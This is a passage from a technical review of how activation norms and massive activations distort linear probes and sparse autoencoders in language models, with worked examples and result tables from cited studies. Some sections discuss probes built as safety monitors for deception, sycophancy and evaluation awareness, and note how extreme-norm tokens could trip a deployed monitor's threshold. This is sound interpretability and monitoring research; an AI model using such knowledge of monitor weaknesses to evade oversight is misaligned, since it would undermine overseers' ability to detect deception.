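| Ordinary, has the property | 20 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| Ordinary, lacks the property | 20 | 0.02 | −3.6 |
| First token of the text | 1,000 | 0.016 | 12.0 |

Two unrelated directions in this space typically have a cosine of about ±1/√4096, or ±0.016. The first token therefore gets the highest score by chance alignment, and an ordinary token would need a cosine of 0.8 to equal it. If the alignment had the opposite sign, the first token would score −20.

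The probe's score is positive when the cosine exceeds −b/(r‖w‖), where r is the activation's norm and b is the offset. If −b/‖w‖ is 4, the cutoff is 0.2 for a norm of 20 but only 0.004 for a norm of 1,000. If b is zero, the norm doesn't affect the yes-or-no answer, but it still affects the ranking of examples and the probe's apparent confidence.

These effects are small when the norms are nearly equal. At the last prompt token in Llama and Qwen models, norms vary by less than 10 per cent, and raising the norm by 8 per cent changes the probe's score only as much as raising the cosine from 0.30 to 0.324 would. The effects become a problem when a probe reads many positions, or reads a model such as Gemma whose norms vary widely even at one position.

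Several choices made before training determine how much the norm interferes.

| Choice | What it discards | How an error shows itself |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only some tokens | Evidence in the other tokens | Accuracy collapses on texts that don't contain the label in words |
| Drop tokens with extreme norms | States that are nearly the same in every text | If they stay in, the loss is worse than guessing in the middle layers |
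| Read the last token | Anything attention has not carried there | Near-chance results where mean pooling works |
| Average over tokens | Position, and signals confined to a few tokens | Scores change with the length of the text |
| Take the highest token score | All tokens but one | The winning token is often the first one or a delimiter |
| Standardise coordinates | Nothing that a linear probe could use | Scores shift on new data if the stored statistics are missing |
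| Divide by the norm | The norm | Accuracy falls below that of a probe on raw states |

### Which tokens to include

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the deception data, the system prompt tells the model to be honest or deceptive, so a probe trained on the prompt tokens could succeed by detecting that instruction's wording. They therefore used only the assistant's unfinished answer, which in their example is 7 of 56 tokens. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which detects unsupported statements, also keeps only the response, because faithful and unfaithful answers to the same passage share all the earlier tokens.

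Chat templates add formatting tokens that are identical in every example. In the high-stakes data they made up 53 per cent of the tokens, and Bajwa and Poesio removed them because they diluted the average. If these tokens had the same states in both classes, they would shrink the difference between the class averages to 47 per cent of its size. The spread within each class would shrink too, so the shrinkage alone would be harmless, but the share of template tokens varies with text length, which adds noise. Removing every template token can discard useful information, because a formatting token that comes after the content can attend to it, and many probes deliberately read the last token of the template.

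The first token needs separate treatment because of its norm. Kim and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the next word from each layer of two models with about 1 billion parameters, one with attention gates and one without. The gated model has much smaller massive activations. In layers 8 to 28 of the ungated model, where massive activations occur, the probes did worse than assigning every word in the vocabulary the same probability. It looked as though these layers had lost the information needed to predict the next word.

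When Kim and colleagues standardised each coordinate and kept the amount of training the same, most of the gap between the two models disappeared. A smaller gap remained in layers 8 to 17, and it vanished when they left out the first token. Training for five epochs at a lower learning rate also largely closed it, even with the first token included. The extreme coordinates had made the probes hard to train, so a poor probe result in the middle layers is weak evidence that a model lacks the information there.

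A tokenizer setting can determine whether a dataset contains such a token. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found massive activations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B only when the input began with the start-of-text marker. Removing the marker also worsened the models' predictions, so it is better to leave it in the input and drop its state from the probe's data.

Dropping the first position may not be enough. According to *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), when a text repeats one word many times, the repeated tokens also develop large norms and draw about as much attention as the first token. A cutoff at ten times the median norm should exclude these tokens as well as full stops and line breaks, provided the same cutoff applies when the probe is used.

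### Pooling over a sequence

Most probes have to turn many token states into one score. Averaging is the simplest way, and it is the baseline in Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). For a linear probe, averaging the scores is the same as scoring the average state. Leaving out the offset,

(1/n) Σ w·h_t = (‖w‖/n) Σ r_t·cos(w, h_t)

Each token therefore contributes to the average in proportion to its norm. Suppose the first token has a projection of 16 on a probe direction of length 1, as in the worked example, and every other token has a projection of 1. A text of 10 tokens then averages 2.5 and a text of 100 tokens averages 1.15, although their other tokens are equally aligned with the probe. A probe trained with the first token included can avoid this by learning weights at right angles to that token's nearly fixed direction. Training without the first token doesn't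 push the probe toward such weights, so its average may still depend on text length when it is later applied to whole texts.

Dividing each state by its norm before averaging gives every token equal weight, while dividing afterwards leaves more weight on tokens with larger norms. In the earlier example of 127 states of norm 10 and one of norm 1,000, the long state contributes a length of 7.8 to the average and all the others together about 0.9, so the average points in almost exactly the direction of the long state. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) includes in its comparison a cosine-similarity probe that normalizes after pooling. The probe pools the states, then subtracts the pooled state's cosine with the average negative example from its cosine with the average positive one. Its score doesn't depend on the norm of the pooled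 state, but it still depends on the norms of the tokens that went into it.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compares the last token with two kinds of pooling. It uses AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

| Concept and model | Last token | Change with highest token score | Change with average state |
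|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment, Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

Taking the highest score was worse in all six cases, but the comparison doesn't show that norms were the cause. In principle, this method is the most exposed to states with large norms, since one token decides the result. However, Sadeghi and Becker had excluded special tokens, and they applied a direction fitted on last tokens to every position, where the classes may differ in other ways. For the average, they fitted a new direction.

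Probing the last token can also work poorly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) probed six models to see whether they represent a prompt as a test. In one, Nemotron3-49B, the last-token probe was near chance everywhere except in the first few layers, so the study also reports an average over the prompt. Bajwa and Poesio likewise found that the best pooling method depends on the behaviour and the data.

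An attention probe gives token t a weight proportional to exp(q·h_t), where q is a learned vector, and then applies a linear probe to the weighted average. A token's norm therefore affects both its weight, exponentially, and its contribution to the average. If q has length 1 and two tokens both have a cosine of 0.1 with it, a norm of 20 gives an exponent of 2 and a norm of 1,000 gives an exponent of 100, so the longer token gets almost all the weight. If the longer token's cosine were −0.1 instead, it would get almost none. Training may therefore teach the probe to ignore a sink almost completely, but a small error in q can make the sink determine nearly the whole score.

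Learned pooling has another weakness, unrelated to norms. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes states by their angles to a set of reference states, which removes the norm. Attention pooling was still consistently worse than averaging when the classes were unbalanced. The paper suggests that when positive examples are rare, the probe gets little training signal for finding the tokens that matter.

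### Standardising, dividing by the norm and regularising

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) notes that most earlier probes used raw activations, and that standardising each coordinate doesn't affect whether a linear probe can separate two classes, though it does change which solution training finds. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) calls standardisation essential, because without it the accuracy of its probes reflected the scale of the activations more than the information in them.

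Regularisation is the main reason a linear probe relies on outlier dimensions. Most probes add a penalty λ‖w‖² to the training loss to avoid fitting noise, and λ is the same for every weight. A coordinate that varies a hundred times as much as another needs only a hundredth of the weight to have the same effect on the score, so it adds one ten-thousandth as much to the penalty. In ridge regression (least squares with this penalty added to the mean squared error) with uncorrelated coordinates, the penalty multiplies each weight by σ_i²/(σ_i² + λ), where σ_i is the standard deviation of coordinate i. With λ = 10, a coordinate with a standard deviation of 1 keeps 9 per cent of its weight and one with a standard deviation of 100 keeps 99.9 per cent. The penalty therefore shrinks the weights on outlier dimensions least, even if those dimensions are uninformative and only help the probe fit noise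 in a small training set.

Standardising makes the regularisation penalty apply equally to all coordinates. But it also makes a coordinate that contains only faint noise count as much as any other.

The right λ depends on the model's scale as well. Sadeghi and Becker fitted directions of the form

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the class averages, Σ is the covariance within the classes and I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives the plain difference of averages, and a small one corrects for directions in which each class is widely spread. The average variance per coordinate, which they call τ, was about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. The best probes in all three models had λ between τ and 10τ. Setting λ = 1 everywhere would mean 100τ in Llama, which is too large, and about 0.0002τ in Gemma, which is far too small. Anyone who copies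 a penalty from another model without standardising can easily make this mistake and conclude that one model represents a concept better than the other.

A probe trained on standardised states needs the means and standard deviations of its training data whenever it is used. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) saves them with each probe and reapplies them to every new dataset. Using the probe's direction on raw states requires dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its coordinate. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns that without this conversion, the direction removed from a state differs from the one the probe scored. *Grounding Probes* folds all its preprocessing into a single weight vector, so scoring a pooled state takes one multiplication by that vector and less than half a millisecond.

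This folding also shows that a probe trained on standardised states still computes a weighted sum of the raw state, so the norm still multiplies the cosine. Only dividing each state by its norm removes that factor, though it doesn't correct for extreme coordinates. When both problems are present, a sensible order is to drop the extreme tokens, divide the remaining states by their norms, and then standardise.

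It is also worth checking which state the software returns. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the state labelled "layer 28" had passed through the final normalisation, but the interventions and the sparse autoencoder used the state before that normalisation.

### Does dividing by the norm lose information?

Aparin and Gaintseva tested this by training three linear probes for each combination of seven models and four datasets. One probe took the raw state h as input, another the direction h/‖h‖, and the third only the norm ‖h‖. The datasets were TruthfulQA for truthfulness, SST-2 and IMDB for sentiment, and CivilComments for toxicity. The table averages the accuracies over the four datasets.

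| Model | Raw state | Direction only | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 81.2% | 81.3% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.5% | 86.6% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 86.7% | 86.5% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 88.3% | 88.4% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 77.3% | 77.6% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 82.4% | 82.2% | 53.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 67.6% | 67.2% | 49.6% |

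The raw and direction-only probes differed by at most 0.9 points in all 28 combinations. The norm-only probes scored between 45.2 and 57.9 per cent. Removing the norm caused a similarly small loss in Vardhan and Teja's part-of-speech probes.

Gemma provides the most informative comparison. Aparin and Gaintseva built their concept directions from the last prompt token, where the Llama and Qwen norms hardly vary. If the probes read the same states, dividing by the norm could not have changed much for those two models. Gemma's norms vary by 53 per cent at that position, yet removing them lowered scores by less than one point on every dataset.

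The result supports dividing by the norm for concepts like these, but it covers only three concepts, each with two classes, because two of the four datasets measure sentiment. On TruthfulQA the norm-only probe scored above 50 per cent in all seven models, with an average of 54.0, which may reflect a weak signal or a slight imbalance between the classes. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a rare state with a large norm might push a deployed monitor over its alarm threshold.

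A linear probe on a single number can only place a cutoff on it. If one class had both the shortest and the longest states, the probe would perform near chance even though the norm was informative. A single norm also cannot describe a pattern across layers or over time. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports that statistics such as the ratio of last-layer to first-layer norm, and the frequency of spikes during generation, differ between kinds of reasoning task. For a new concept, it is easy to repeat the three-probe comparison and add a small nonlinear classifier that takes the norms from several layers as input.

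### Probing with noise

An earlier method already allowed for nonlinear effects. Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, studied sentence vectors, which they made by averaging word vectors from BERT or from GloVe, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector. They trained a small neural network as the probe and then destroyed one part of the vectors at a time:

1. To remove the norm, they rescaled each vector to a random length and kept its direction.
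2. To remove the direction, they replaced each vector with a random one of the same length.
3. To remove both, they did the two together.

If the probe beats chance when only the norm is left, and falls to chance when the norm is also removed, the norm must carry some information about the task. Each probe was trained 50 times to measure the random variation.

On most of ten language tasks, the norm alone did no better than chance. In the exceptions, it did only slightly better. BERT's norm gave an AUROC of 0.556 for detecting two swapped words and 0.527 for detecting a word that didn't belong, and GloVe's gave 0.548 for sentence length. Removing the norm barely hurt performance. BERT's score for swapped words fell only from 0.938 to 0.937, so the direction contained nearly everything the probe could use.

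The GloVe result for sentence length is probably a by-product of averaging. The average of n unrelated vectors of equal norm has a norm smaller by a factor of √n, so longer sentences get vectors with smaller norms. Averaging can also make the norm of any mean-pooled state depend on text length, and a probe may rely on this if one class has longer texts.

Klubička and Kelleher randomised the norm instead of dividing by it because division left the label correlated with a related quantity, the sum of the absolute coordinates. For swapped words, this correlation was −0.39 before they scaled BERT's vectors to length 1 and −0.44 afterwards. In a vector of length 1, the sum measures how evenly the length is spread over the coordinates, which is a property of the vector's direction, so the remaining correlation does not come from leftover magnitude.

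Two later studies with the same method reached opposite results. *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things* (2023) probed for whether a phrase such as "hit the road" was meant literally. In BERT, the norm had a correlation of −0.18 with the label, but the norm-only probe scored 0.499. *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information* (2023) probed for which of two words was more general, as "animal" is to "dog". With ordinary GloVe vectors, the norm-only probe scored 0.500, no better than chance. It scored 0.662 with GloVe vectors trained on about 9 million tokens of artificial text, generated by random walks through a dictionary's hierarchy of word meanings. Randomising the norm of these vectors lowered the full probe's score from 0.882 to 0.844, so the norm contained information that the probe could not recover from the direction. However, these vectors did not come from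 a language model.

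## Training a sparse dictionary on activations of unequal norm

A linear probe multiplies an activation's norm by how closely its direction matches the probe's. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes tens of thousands of these products for each token and keeps only a few, so the norm can affect which features seem to be present as well as how strong they look. The norm also affects what the SAE learns, because training minimizes reconstruction error and activations with large norms can produce the largest errors.

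### Encoder, decoder and selection rule

The encoder gives every feature a score, a selection rule sets most scores to zero, and the decoder adds up the directions of the features that remain:

score_i = w_i·(h − m) + b_i

z_i = score_i if feature i stays active, and 0 otherwise

ĥ = m + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + z₃v₃ + …

Here w_i is the encoder vector of feature i, v_i is its direction in the dictionary, and z_i is its coefficient. The vector m and the numbers b_i are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². A dictionary often has 16 times as many directions as the state has coordinates, so accurate reconstruction is informative only if few features are active at once. Four rules limit the number of active features.

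| Rule | Features that stay active | What limits their number |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | All with positive scores | A penalty λ(z₁ + z₂ + …) added to the loss |
| TopK | The k highest scores at each token | The choice of k |
| BatchTopK | The kN highest scores in a batch of N tokens | An average of k per token |
| JumpReLU | Scores above a learned threshold for each feature | A penalty on the number of active features |

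In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the earlier L1 penalty with TopK and got better reconstructions from the same number of active features.

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) also describes a loophole in the L1 penalty. Halving the encoder's weights and offsets while doubling every v_i leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty. Repeating this takes the penalty towards zero without switching off any feature. Most recipes close the loophole by resetting each v_i to length 1 after every training step. The alternative is to multiply each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its v_i.

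### Where the norm enters

The squared error gives long states more weight. If an SAE reconstructs two states of norm 10 and 50, each with a relative error of 20 per cent, the errors have lengths 2 and 10, and their squares are 4 and 100. The longer state therefore contributes 25 times as much to the training loss.

The encoder's scores also grow with the norm, but the effect on which features are selected depends on the selection rule. Under TopK, the norm multiplies all the scores at a token equally, so apart from the offsets it doesn't change which k features are selected. BatchTopK instead selects the highest scores across all the tokens in a batch. If the lowest selected score is 5, a feature needs a cosine of 0.5 at a token of norm 10 but only 0.1 at a token of norm 50. A JumpReLU threshold has the same effect.

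The L1 penalty depends on scale in a different way. Suppose a state consists of one feature at strength x, with a direction of length 1. The loss is then

(x − z)² + λz

which is smallest at z = x − λ/2. With λ = 2, the penalty takes 1 off every coefficient, so a strength of 10 becomes 9, a strength of 2 becomes 1, and anything below 1 disappears. Brzozowski and Chung call this feature shrinkage, and avoiding it was one of Gao and colleagues' reasons for adopting TopK.

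In this simple case, every input loses the same absolute amount to shrinkage, so short inputs lose a larger fraction. The blog post *normalizing sparse autoencoders* instead predicts that shrinkage will be more evident for inputs with high norms. It also reports that the number of active features differed greatly between layers when SAEs were trained on several layers at once. This fits the calculation, because more coefficients exceed λ/2 in layers where states are long.

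### Dividing a whole layer by one number

Differences between layers were the problem that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, set out to correct. They trained more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs for Google DeepMind, covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models, and wanted to use the same training settings throughout. Raw norms varied by orders of magnitude between layers and between places within a layer. They therefore divided all the activations from one place by a single number,

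c = √(average of ‖h‖²)

so that the mean squared norm became 1. After training, they folded c into the SAE's weights, and users can feed in raw activations.

This makes layers comparable but doesn't change the ratios between token norms within a layer. States of norm 10 and 50 become states of norm 10/c and 50/c, so the second is still five times as long as the first, scores five times as high for the same cosine, and counts 25 times as much in the loss.

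Lieberum and colleagues also left out padding and the markers for the beginning and end of a text. This removes some very long states and also changes c. In the earlier example of 127 states of norm 10 and one of norm 1,000, c is about 89, so the ordinary states shrink to a norm of 0.11. Without the long state, c is 10 and the ordinary states have a norm of 1. An L1 penalty that takes 5 per cent off a coefficient of 1 takes almost half off a coefficient of 0.11.

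Leaving out special tokens works well in Gemma. Delisle and Tan found that it cut the first principal component's share of the variance in Gemma-2-2B from 77 to 15 per cent. Leaving them out wouldn't be enough in Qwen-2.5-7B, where ordinary tokens also have massive activations. Some researchers still divide all activations by one number, for instance in the TopK SAEs of *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026).

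### Normalising or dropping individual tokens

Gao and colleagues went further than Gemma Scope by subtracting the mean of each state's coordinates and scaling every state to length 1, both before encoding and when measuring the error. The inner product of such an input with an encoder vector is close to a cosine score, apart from the encoder vector's length and the effect of the offset m.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) trains one SAE on states from many layers. It standardises each token's coordinates and also divides each token's error by the token's squared norm. The division is almost redundant because a standardised state of width d always has a squared norm of about d, so every token's error is scaled by nearly the same factor.

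A third option is to drop the extreme tokens from the training data. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides TopK SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models. Delisle and Tan report that its training excluded activations with extreme norms. They compared both options with a standard SAE by replacing the model's states with the SAE's reconstructions and measuring the next-word loss.

| Model | Standard SAE | Each token normalised | Trained without long tokens |
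|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.11 | 4.13 | 5.32 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.50 | 2.66 | 2.87 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.04 | 3.04 | 3.77 |

Normalising each token's activation made little difference in three models and was harmful in Qwen. This may be because normalising gives massive activations no more weight than any others, so the SAE reconstructs them less precisely, and the model's attention sinks depend on them.

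The SAEs trained without long tokens did badly because the test included those tokens. On ordinary tokens alone, their reconstructions were slightly better than the standard SAE's in GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, but worse in Qwen. Anyone who trains an SAE this way should leave the original states of the long tokens in place when inserting reconstructions into the model.

### A score with an adjustable exponent

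Naihin and Stambler change the encoder instead of the data. They argue that an SAE should detect what the next block reads, which is mainly direction, and cite the 219-fold ratio from their swap experiment as support. Their score is

score_i = e^β · ‖h − m‖^a · cos(h − m, w_i) + b_i

where a and β are learned. At a = 1 this is the ordinary inner product with encoder vectors of length 1, up to a constant factor. At a = 0 the norm drops out and only the cosine counts. The decoder and the squared error stay the same.

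The exponent can reverse the order of two tokens. The table leaves out e^β and b_i, which are the same for both.

| Token | Score at a = 1 | Score at a = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm 10, cosine 0.6 | 6 | 1.09 |
| Norm 50, cosine 0.15 | 7.5 | 0.41 |

The inner product ranks the longer token first, although its match is four times weaker. With an exponent of a = 0.26, a fivefold difference in norm raises the score by only about 50%, so the token with the better match ranks first. The order changes at a ≈ 0.86.

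The inner product ranks these tokens correctly by squared error. Adding a feature with a unit-length direction can reduce a token's squared error by the square of the token's projection onto that direction, which is 36 for the first token and 56 for the second. The case for the cosine score therefore assumes that raw squared error is a poor guide to which features matter, even though Naihin and Stambler still train with it.

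In early runs, a pure cosine score explained less than 1 per cent of the variance at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, where the typical norm is about 407. It also left 97 per cent of features dead, meaning that they never fired. Cosines are at most 1 and an average token has 80 active features, so the coefficients can't add up to a vector longer than about 80. A learned exponent passes some of the norm to the decoder.

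Naihin and Stambler tried both a single exponent for the whole dictionary and a shared exponent with a learned adjustment for each feature. At layer 18, the single exponent settled at 0.26. The per-feature exponents averaged 0.08, and none exceeded 0.5. Naihin and Stambler interpret these low values as a sign that training favors direction, since the exponents could have returned to a = 1.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because every exponent started at 0. At layer 27 the average per-feature exponent rose from about 0.01 after 5 million tokens of training to 0.11 after 50 million and 0.36 after 500 million, and it may not have finished rising. Starting some runs at a = 1 would be a fairer test.

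### Better single features at equal reconstruction

The main comparison used layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, 500 million tokens of web text, 65,536 features and BatchTopK with k = 80. All three SAEs explained 77 per cent of the variance. Naihin and Stambler tested the features with single-feature probing, which finds the one feature that best predicts a label and measures its accuracy. The average accuracy over eight datasets and three training seeds was 0.667 for the standard SAE, 0.808 with a single exponent and 0.813 with per-feature exponents.

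The gain was very uneven. The following figures come from one seed, with three sets of professions averaged.

| Label | Standard | Single exponent | Per-feature exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language | 0.644 | 0.986 | 0.992 |
| Programming language | 0.515 | 0.700 | 0.813 |
| Profession | 0.613 | 0.779 | 0.795 |
| News topic | 0.705 | 0.736 | 0.735 |
| Product category | 0.712 | 0.713 | 0.715 |
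| Sentiment | 0.915 | 0.924 | 0.880 |

Most of the improvement is possible without a learned exponent. Another variant uses the pure cosine for its coefficients and then rescales the reconstruction to the norm of the input. It reached 0.783 in a single run.

The size of the gain is less certain than the small variation between seeds suggests. Three smaller experiments used the same model, layer, dictionary size and k, each with 50 million tokens. The standard SAE scored 0.530, 0.694 and 0.731, and the cosine SAEs scored 0.648, 0.766 and 0.816. Something other than the reported settings must have moved the baseline by 20 points, which is more than the headline gain. The cosine SAEs still scored 7 to 12 points higher each time.

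### The failure on the longest tokens

Naihin and Stambler sorted tokens by norm into four equal groups. In the three groups with lower norms, the standard and cosine SAEs reconstructed equally well. In the group with the highest norms, the standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the original states. Its share of variance explained there was −184, so its squared error was 185 times the variance within that group. An independently trained SAE scored −136. The cosine SAEs did much better, at 0.33 and 0.25, but still scored far below their 0.73 to 0.78 on the other tokens.

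This failure is hard to reconcile with the standard SAE's overall score of 0.77. If a reconstruction is 9.5 times as long as the state, the error is at least 8.5 times the state's norm, and the squared error is at least 72 times the squared norm. If this were typical of the longest quarter, the squared error averaged over all tokens would be at least 18 times the total variance, but a score of 0.77 allows only 0.23 times. Naihin and Stambler's explanation, that the variance within the longest quarter is small compared with the overall variance, doesn't resolve the conflict. The overall score probably leaves out some of the tokens that cause the failure.

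Massive activations probably caused the failure. The 0.8 per cent of tokens that Delisle and Tan's cutoffs removed at this layer all fall in the longest quarter and make up about 3 per cent of it. The failure also resembles that of Delisle and Tan's SAEs that had never trained on such tokens, whose squared error over all tokens was 3.5 times the total variance in GPT-2 and 6.4 times in Gemma-2-2B. Naihin and Stambler do not report excluding long tokens from training, so the cause is uncertain. But the result is better evidence of a problem with a few extreme activations than with the whole longest quarter.

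### Gradients, selection rules and swapped scores

The cosine score might help only because it changes the training signal. With an inner product, an encoder vector's gradient is proportional to the token's norm. For the typical feature in the standard SAE, gradients were 1.6 to 2.0 times as large on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms as on the quarter with the smallest. In the cosine SAE, this ratio was 0.8 to 1.0.

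To test this explanation, Naihin and Stambler kept the inner product but divided each token's loss by its norm or by its squared norm. Single-feature accuracy rose from 0.530 to 0.532 and 0.536, respectively, while the cosine SAE reached 0.648. Equal gradients therefore explain very little of the gain. Dividing by the squared norm also makes the loss depend on relative error, so giving high-norm tokens too much weight in training isn't the main problem either.

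Competition between tokens explains only part of the gain. Under per-token TopK, where the activation norm has almost no effect on which features are selected, the cosine score still raised accuracy from 0.731 to 0.802. Under a variant that keeps the largest scores of either sign, it raised accuracy from 0.690 to 0.827. More than 90 per cent of the features in the standard SAEs in these runs were dead, because features with long encoder vectors filled most of the places. Setting all encoder vectors to length 1 revived every feature in the either-sign variant but didn't improve accuracy.

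The most revealing control swaps the scores after training and leaves the weights alone.

| Trained with | Read with | Variance explained | Single-feature accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | Inner product | 0.709 | 0.694 |
| Inner product | Cosine | 0.599 | 0.763 |
| Cosine | Cosine | 0.707 | 0.766 |
| Cosine | Inner product | 0.612 | 0.698 |

Accuracy depends almost entirely on the score used for reading. A standard dictionary read with the cosine score is as accurate as one trained with it, so the problem is much the same as for a linear probe. Swapping the score after training makes reconstruction worse, so Naihin and Stambler still recommend training with the cosine score. But someone who only wants to classify texts with an existing SAE could try rescoring its features before training a new one.

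### Do most standard features detect norm?

Naihin and Stambler claim that a standard SAE uses most of its capacity for features that detect a token's norm instead of its content. They paired a feature from the standard dictionary with one from the cosine dictionary if their directions had a cosine above 0.7 and their activations a correlation of at least 0.7. Only 8,661 standard features had a match. They describe the other 55,789, or 87 per cent, as conditioned on the norm.

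The lack of a match doesn't show that a feature detects norm. About 55,200 cosine features (85 per cent) also have no match, and nobody concludes that they detect norm. Many features also have no match between SAEs that differ only in their random seed. The test is also biased against matches, because a few huge activations at high-norm tokens can greatly lower the correlation between two features that agree everywhere else. In a sample of 1,000 features, 31 per cent had a match when compared by direction alone.

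The tokens on which the features fire are better evidence. The unmatched standard features had 86 per cent of their activations on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms, compared with 57 per cent for the unmatched cosine features. A feature whose firing did not depend on the norm would have about 25 per cent.

A feature can fire mostly on high-norm tokens without representing norm. Suppose ordinary tokens have a norm of 200, and 0.8 per cent of tokens have a norm of 10,000. If a feature fires when its score exceeds 40, it needs a cosine above 0.2 at an ordinary token but only above 0.004 at an extreme one. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, about 40 per cent of random directions exceed 0.004, so about 26,000 of 65,536 features would fire at every extreme token. Even if 80 features fire at every ordinary token, regardless of its norm, the quarter of tokens with the highest norms still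 accounts for 79 per cent of all feature firings. Every feature could represent content and fire on the extreme tokens only because their norms are so large.

Naihin and Stambler's figures suggest that something like this happens. The unmatched standard features fired at an average norm of 9,689, or 48 times the average norm of a token. An average this high points to a few extreme tokens.

They also found that the unmatched standard features added nothing to accuracy when a probe could use five features, while the unmatched cosine features added 7.8 points. When each SAE could use only its matched features, the accuracy gap for single-feature probes shrank from 14.9 points to 2.0. They conclude that about 87 per cent of the gain comes from concepts that the standard SAE never learned. The swapped scores contradict this, because the standard SAE's weights supported nearly the same accuracy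 once the norm was removed from the score. The evidence supports the more limited claim that tokens with large activation norms distort the readings of many standard features.

Automated interpretability scores support the same conclusion. To produce these scores, a language model describes a feature from the texts that activate it most, then uses the description to predict where else the feature fires. Predictions were at least 50 per cent accurate for 20.1 per cent of standard features, 21.3 per cent with a single exponent and 19.2 per cent with per-feature exponents. These percentages are similar, whereas a clear difference would be likely if most standard features detected only norm and most cosine features detected content.

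### Removing features

Probing measures correlation, so Naihin and Stambler also removed the features that best predicted a concept and measured the effect on the model's output. They divided the effect on the target concept by the effect on everything else.

| Features removed | Standard | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 4.7 | 14.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 13.9 |
| 500 | 1.4 | 21.8 |

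Removing 500 features had similar intended effects, 0.44 for the standard SAE and 0.37 for the cosine SAE, but the side effects were 0.30 and 0.017 respectively. This is the strongest practical argument for the cosine score because it concerns effects on the model, not just what a classifier can read. It doesn't show that the removed features represent norm, because if many of them also fire on massive activations, removing hundreds at once would disturb the attention sinks and damage predictions of every kind.

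The difference is small when few features are involved. Amplifying or weakening single features changed the output about equally in both dictionaries, though this test covered only 20 features.

### Where the advantage disappears

Sentiment is the only label on which a cosine SAE did worse than the standard SAE, and this happened only with per-feature exponents. The version with a single exponent did slightly better. Naihin and Stambler suggest that magnitude carries information about sentiment. Aparin and Gaintseva's probes give little support to this, because dividing by the norm changed the probes' accuracy on two sentiment datasets by less than a point. The per-feature SAE may instead spread sentiment over more features, which would lower its score on a test of single features.

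The advantage also depends on the model, and was only 3.4 points in Gemma-2-2B. In the LayerNorm models (two Pythia models and Falcon-7B), the cosine SAEs still reconstructed somewhat better, even at the deep layers where cosine no longer predicts a feature's effect better than projection does. Naihin and Stambler tentatively suggest that cosine loses its predictive advantage there because the mean of a state's coordinates carries information about the norm into the next block. But LayerNorm removes both the mean and the scale, so the block can't recover the norm from the mean. A more direct test would subtract the mean before computing the cosine, so that the score uses the same direction as the block.

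Naihin and Stambler tested no model above 8 billion parameters and no chat model, and they could not get JumpReLU SAEs to the same sparsity for a fair comparison. The cosine SAEs were also more sensitive to changes in scale. When norms were randomly multiplied by 0.5 to 2 during training, the share of variance they explained fell by 4.5 to 5.8 per cent, compared with 1.8 to 3.4 per cent for the standard SAE.

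Someone choosing between the two scores could run a comparison that is still missing, by repeating the probing and removal tests while ignoring all feature activations at tokens whose norm is more than ten times the median. If the standard SAE then does as well as the cosine-score SAE, filtering those tokens is enough. If it doesn't, differences in norm among ordinary tokens also matter, and the cosine score justifies retraining.

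## Judging a sparse dictionary when one direction dominates

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how much variance its reconstructions explain, and a single feature by how much the model's predictions worsen when they remove it. Delisle and Tan show that massive activations can make both measures misleading. They trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of the ten models in which they had measured PC1 shares of 70 to 99.9 per cent. Each SAE had four times as many features as the state has coordinates, with 64 features active at each token. They trained the SAEs on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, split into pieces of at most 128 tokens.

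### From reported error to error outside PC1

Many SAE papers report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the average squared error divided by the total variance. The error at each token has a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and the squares of the two parts add up. If w is PC1's share of the variance, then

FVU = w·FVU_PC1 + (1 − w)·FVU_rest

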